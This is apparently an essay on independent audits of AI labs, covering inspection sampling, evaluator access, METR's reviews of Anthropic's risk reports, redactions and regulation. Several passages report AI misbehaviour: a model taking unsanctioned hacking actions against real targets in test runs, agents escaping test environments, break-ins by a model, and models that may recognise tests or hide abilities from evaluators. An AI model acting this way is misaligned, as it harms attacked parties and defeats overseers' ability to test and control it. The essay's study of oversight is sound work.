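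In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, and found it in order. After the 1991 Gulf War it emerged that Iraq had been working towards a bomb in places the inspectors did not visit, some of them at a research centre they did visit. The agency's member states responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors access to more places. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, but if they are already at a site for another inspection, they can ask to see any other building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases.

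The protocol also permits managed access, which lets the host protect commercial as well as military secrets, as long as inspectors can still do the work needed to give credible assurance that nothing is hidden. The protocol works only while the host cooperates, and Iran stopped applying it in February 2021.

An AI lab could adapt both ideas. It could black out the name of an unreleased model and the method of a test, but leave the date, pass mark, result and signature visible. For a sensitive log, an engineer could run a search in front of the inspector, showing how many severe alerts stayed open for more than 30 minutes but not their contents. Software is harder to check than a storeroom, though, because nerve agent leaves traces that its owner may be unable to remove, while a record contains only what somebody entered and may have edited since.

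### Why should the visitor draw the records?

Suppose a lab has 10,000 records of safety tests, and 5% are defective, for example because somebody marked a failed test as a pass. A random sample of 60 records has about a 4.6% chance (0.95^60) of containing no defective ones. If the lab picks the 60 itself, it has 9,500 sound records to choose from and can present a perfect set every time.

A perfect set drawn at random has a likelihood ratio of about 22, meaning it is that many times more likely at a lab with no defects than at this one. A perfect set that the company chose has a ratio of 1, because either lab could produce one.

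Random drawing works less well when defects are rare. The table gives the chance that a random sample misses every defect.

| Records drawn | 5% defective | 1% defective | 0.1% defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 60 | 4.6% | 55% | 94% |
| 300 | Almost 0% | 5% | 74% |

A sample of 60 would almost certainly miss a single disastrous decision among thousands of routine ones. To find it, the visitor would need a reason to check particular decisions, such as those made in the week before a rushed release.

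These figures also assume that the reader recognises every defect in the records they read. A reader who recognises only half of them would find no defects in the 60 records 22% of the time, rather than 4.6%. The sample also cannot include records that the company left off the list or never made.

### How would a two-day lab visit work?

Some weeks before a visit designed on these lines, a university or foundation would choose the visitor and agree to pay the costs. The company and the visitor would publish their terms before the visit, including what is off limits and who may see the draft. The company could check the draft for secrets but not for tone, and the published account would show where the company had made cuts.

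The company would then hand over a numbered list of the past year's safety tests, severe alerts and release decisions. Old records have an advantage over anything the visitor watches, because staff wrote them before they knew anyone was coming. For the same reason, the company should freeze the files as soon as it agrees to the visit.

On the first morning, the visitor would use random numbers to pick 60 records. Reading them at 15 minutes each would take one person 15 hours, nearly the whole visit, so the visitor should bring a specialist who could share the reading and judge how well the company had designed its tests. They would also choose a few more records from around the dates of known incidents. Later, someone else would reread a random fifth of the 60, as in Gujarat.

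The company would know to expect further requests but not what they would be. On the second day, the visitor might ask to see last Tuesday night's alerts within two hours, or to speak to whoever was on call. This should be easy for a company with well-kept records and harder for one that had prepared only the files it expected to show.

The visitor would choose whom to interview from a staff list and talk to them without a press officer present, preferably outside the office. The company would promise in writing not to punish anyone for what they said, and would waive confidentiality agreements for questions about safety. Workers at Ali Enterprises had feared for their jobs, and a private room alone might not have reassured them. The visitor should also call some former employees, and interview enough staff that managers cannot easily guess who said what.

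The company could refuse any request, but the visitor would record each refusal, the reason, who made the decision and what the company offered instead. Readers would get this log with the article, so they could see whether the company had withheld a few files to protect an unreleased model or refused every request about one incident.

All this would burden the company far more than a tour. If a lawyer and an engineer each spent an hour preparing each record, 60 records would take 120 hours, or three working weeks for one person. Managers would have to pull busy people off their work at short notice. A visitor could leak something despite the precautions, and opponents in a lawsuit might ask for whatever the visitor had seen. Staff who expected strangers to read their test reports might write them less frankly.

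Even a good company would risk some embarrassment. If only 1% of its records were defective, a random sample of 60 would still have a 45% chance of including at least one defective record. A headline about that one record would be unfair, so the visitor should also report how many records were sound. A favourable report based on a random sample would be far more credible than one based on a tour.

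Even if all sixty records were sound, they would not show that the tests were adequate or how the model behaves with customers. Staff might also have settled the most important question in an unrecorded conversation. The visit would end on the second evening, and lab staff might then relax, as hospital staff may have done in America, where death rates rose again once the surveyors had gone.

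## What does independent access to AI labs add, and where does it fall short?

Staff from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of advanced AI, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Their work was equivalent to two and a half people working full time, or about 140 working days, according to figures in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The Christian leaders who visited in March had two days. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and went through internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. With that much time and material, an outsider can check things that no guest could. But METR still needed Anthropic's permission to enter, and Anthropic decided how much of the evidence METR could publish.

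### What can each kind of access check?

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. Black-box access lets an auditor send a model questions and read its answers. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the numbers that make up the model and the calculations it performs to produce an answer. Outside-the-box access gives the auditor other information about the model, such as documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

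Querying a model can show that it can do something, but is much worse at showing that it cannot. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, so the tasks were too easy to establish that limit. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident judgement would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

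An evaluator who controls the queries can also run experiments. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of the hacking test by AISI, the British government's testing body. AISI later replayed the scenario with some details changed, as described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when AISI asked the model separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. A visitor on a guided tour who asked the model the same question would probably have heard the reassuring answer and had no way to test it.

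White-box access could help with models that recognise tests. If an auditor found the internal signal a model uses to tell a test from real work, they could suppress it and see whether the model behaved worse. They could also retrain a copy of the model to find out whether it had been hiding an ability. These methods are new, and researchers still understand only a small part of what happens inside a large model. Companies also guard the internals more closely than anything else, because anyone who copies them has copied the product.

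Documents and logs can expose mistakes that talking to the model would not reveal. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic surveyed staff about how they used Claude. METR (2026) reviewed the report with access to some non-public material and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. One answer would hardly matter in a large survey, but METR thought this survey was too small to show much even without the error.

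A company can learn something just by gathering files for an outside reviewer. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins by Claude and found only three of the four incidents it has now disclosed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff were assembling transcripts for METR in August when they found a set the search had missed, which contained the fourth incident, from January.

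Staff can tell an auditor what nobody wrote down or what managers ignored. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from twenty House Democrats that draws on New York Times reporting. By that account, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. An evaluator who had interviewed either employee that spring might have learned of the weakness before any agent exploited it.

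### How much assurance does an audit give?

Readers of an audit need to know how much of it rests on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show this. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. Level 2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, requires auditors to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine risks across the whole organisation.

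Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Auditors would need Level 4 to rule out that the company had deceived them about something important. On this view, no audit of an AI lab today could rule out a determined deception, although it could make one much harder.

The proposal would also let auditors choose their own measures instead of confirming results the company has selected. A company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse when they stopped being true, for instance because the company had replaced the model.

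Three of the paper's many authors work at METR and several others at organisations that assess AI, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. But they also want a separate body to oversee auditors and strike off bad ones, which would make their own work harder.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out how dangerous the company thinks its models are. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report is 186 pages long, and the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had gone up from "very low" to "low". This is the threat that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend and causes serious harm.

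Anthropic's case for a "low" rating has eight numbered claims, most of which concern capabilities, alignment or safeguards. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that nobody has noticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm if a model did misbehave. A reader could accept the rating for any of these reasons.

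On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

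The reason for a low risk rating matters because a company's models become more capable with each release. Risk that is low because of good safeguards may stay low as long as the safeguards keep up, but risk that is low because the models are weak rises with each release.

A visitor to Anthropic that summer could have met the people who wrote the report, found them thoughtful and worried, and been told, accurately, that they rated the risk as low. The visitor might then have written that the risk was low because a careful company had its models under control. METR's staff agreed that the risk was low but came close to rejecting that explanation.

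They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons to withhold the examples, but people who read only the public version got too favourable an impression, and a tour would not have corrected it.

METR also had little material to review. Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. It would rank low on the scale of assurance levels because the reviewers were checking Anthropic's argument against Anthropic's own account of the evidence. A year earlier, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had shared other material as well as drafts of the report.

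Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It did neither, which counts in its favour given how critical the review was. METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments but did not alter its conclusions.

Even an unused veto can weaken the evidence if readers do not know that a review is under way. Suppose an evaluator finds serious faults at 70% of unsound companies and 10% of sound ones (invented figures), and every company vetoes a critical review. Out of 100 companies of each kind, 90 sound ones and 30 unsound ones publish a favourable review, so a company with a published review has a 75% chance of being sound. If a reader knows that a review took place but was not published, the chance falls to 12.5%, because only 10 of the 80 companies that used their veto are sound. A reader who never heard about the review cannot infer anything from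 its absence. Announcing every review when it begins would therefore remove much of a veto's power.

Five days before METR published, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team's later work. The company argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would let evaluators see the information and report their evidence and conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the six evaluators can publish without a veto. They have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic can still insist on some redactions. These terms address how little METR had seen, but not its criticism of the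 report or of the monitoring.

### What did closer access reveal?

METR published the results of its eleven weeks at Anthropic on 5 November. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the speed-up were 1.3 times or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up.

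The pace matters because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for when AI greatly accelerates its own development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold.

The public version of Anthropic's August report was more reassuring than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed a factor of two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's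 indicators. The public statement may well have been true, but few readers would have guessed that the estimate was so close to two.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help its competitors build AI faster. In METR's earlier pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), redactions had seldom affected anything important to the conclusions.

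Anthropic's reason is serious, because anyone worried about the speed of AI development should not want one lab's methods to spread to the rest. As a useful safeguard, METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A journalist's readers rarely get such a list. But METR's readers still have to trust its judgement on the central question, much as a profile's readers have to trust its writer.

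In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, argues that evaluators should publish their evidence. Cotra accepts that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should not also have to trust them on hard, unsettled scientific questions. If the evidence is published, other companies can copy what works, scientists outside the industry can join the argument, and everyone can see which evaluators are good. Without it, a company could hire a friendly evaluator and few people would notice. Cotra acknowledges that redactions and staff shortages will prevent full openness, and that even the Hugging Face report left out the instructions its investigators gave to the AI models they used.

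### How can access be withdrawn?

AISI lost access to an important model less than two months after it reported that Mythos 5 had attacked real targets. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The official explanation was that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, and announced that only a set of American organisations could use it.

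A model that is good at hacking may well find weaknesses in government networks, so it was reasonable for the government to want to test it first. There is no sign that either company was trying to avoid AISI's tests. But leading labs had given AISI access to their models voluntarily, and AISI had no right to insist on testing when another government intervened.

On 12 October the UK government announced that AISI would keep its early access after all. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was "very confident" that it would be able to test the latest models. When a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

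Access to staff can shrink without anyone cancelling an agreement. On 9 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for a "breach of trust". It accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press (2026) reports the researchers' response in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. All three accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety.

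The dispute is partly about private messages. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, METR's partner in the Hugging Face investigation. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company. Constantin reports that the House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal.

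Outsiders cannot settle this, and the disappearing messages make it harder to judge. OpenAI needs some rules about what staff may pass on, and it had given METR and Redwood deep access that year, including for a test of its monitoring system. But an OpenAI engineer who has read about the case may not know which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and the cautious choice is to say less. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. An evaluator could keep access to the same documents and logs but find that staff were no longer willing to explain them.

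### What does the law compel?

The European Commission has the strongest powers. In May 2026 its officials had to travel to San Francisco to ask for access to Mythos. Since 2 August, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself and restrict their access to the European market. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

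It is unclear how far these powers extend inside a lab. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers argue the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could examine a released model but not the stage of development at which the Hugging Face breach occurred. Formal investigations may soon settle the question. Reuters reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open them into both companies as early as that month.

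In the United States, California has gone furthest towards regulating audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls it the first framework of its kind in the country. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that the bill requires a state agency to certify independent organisations to test frontier models by 1 January 2028. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity.

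These laws determine who may call themselves an auditor but, as CIO Dive describes them, do not require any company to give one access. They could still make California's older law, SB 53, more effective. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, and SB 813 concerns audits of compliance with state law, so a certified organisation could check whether a developer follows its framework. Such an audit would not show whether the framework is good enough. An earlier version of SB 813 also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to a California State Assembly analysis, and those would come closer to showing this.

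The rest of the American system relies mostly on promises. AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government review models before release. OpenAI has asked Congress to go further. Its requests include common rules for independent assessment and compulsory tests of a model's alignment before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Stanciuc warns that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind.

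A federal law could also weaken state laws. Mowshowitz writes that a draft bill by Anthropic, which leaked in the autumn, would have overridden so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the bill better but defended its overall record.

### How strong are the objections to outside audits?

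Labs have good reason to worry about security. A spy could bribe or hack any outsider with a login, and evaluators need to see the same material a thief would want. The risk is lower if they work on company equipment at the company's premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarise material that no outsider may read. Inspectors at chemical plants already work under similar managed access.

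Trade secrets are a better reason for redacting an audit report than for keeping auditors out, because auditors can see a secret without publishing it. But a company that decides what is secret can also hide what is embarrassing. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator, while the public gets a shorter one. If a regulator could compare the two, it would notice redactions that protected only the company's reputation.

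Outsiders can be useful without knowing more than a company's staff, as long as they check what the staff have stopped checking. A company might also object that its own staff understand its models better than any visitor. They probably do, but they still miss things. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in its August report that a gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The missing survey answer and the fourth hacking incident are smaller examples.

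Evaluators can struggle to pay for investigations that AI companies can easily afford. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 worth of AI, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. Without that help, a nonprofit might have had to do a smaller investigation. The donation also meant that METR analysed the attack with a model from the same family as those that had carried it out. There is no evidence that this distorted the findings, but an evaluator should be able to choose a different company's model, and a central fund like the one in the Gujarat experiment could pay for it.

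The shortage of qualified people is harder to fix with money. METR wrote nearly all the reviews described here, and its team inside Anthropic has six members. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, pointed out that access is of little use without expertise and repeatable tests. If the law suddenly required audits of every frontier lab, many of the new auditors would be inexperienced, and companies would find it easier to pick a lenient one. This is a reason to phase in the requirement, starting with the largest labs.

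Cotra raises a different doubt, that it may be too early to talk of audits. An auditor needs a definite claim to check, but companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to prove or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra would rather have evaluators produce new evidence, as scientists do. This doubt applies to the hardest questions about alignment, but much less to whether a test environment was sealed, whether monitors covered every training run, or whether staff answered an alert in time.

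*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

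METR's record is a partial answer. It takes no payment from Anthropic, and it has criticised the company's work publicly and in detail, which a compliant evaluator would avoid. But it agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all four of its reviews described here, from October 2025 to November 2026. The risk may really have been low, or an evaluator that depends on the company may find it easier to criticise its reasoning than to reject its conclusion. The May 2026 review is some evidence against the second explanation. METR wrote in it that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the company's evidence alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

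Gyges is right about authority. When Amodei proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies, he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. A bank cannot send its supervisors away when it dislikes their findings, because the regulator placed them there under its legal powers. METR's six evaluators have no such legal backing, since they work at Anthropic at the company's invitation.
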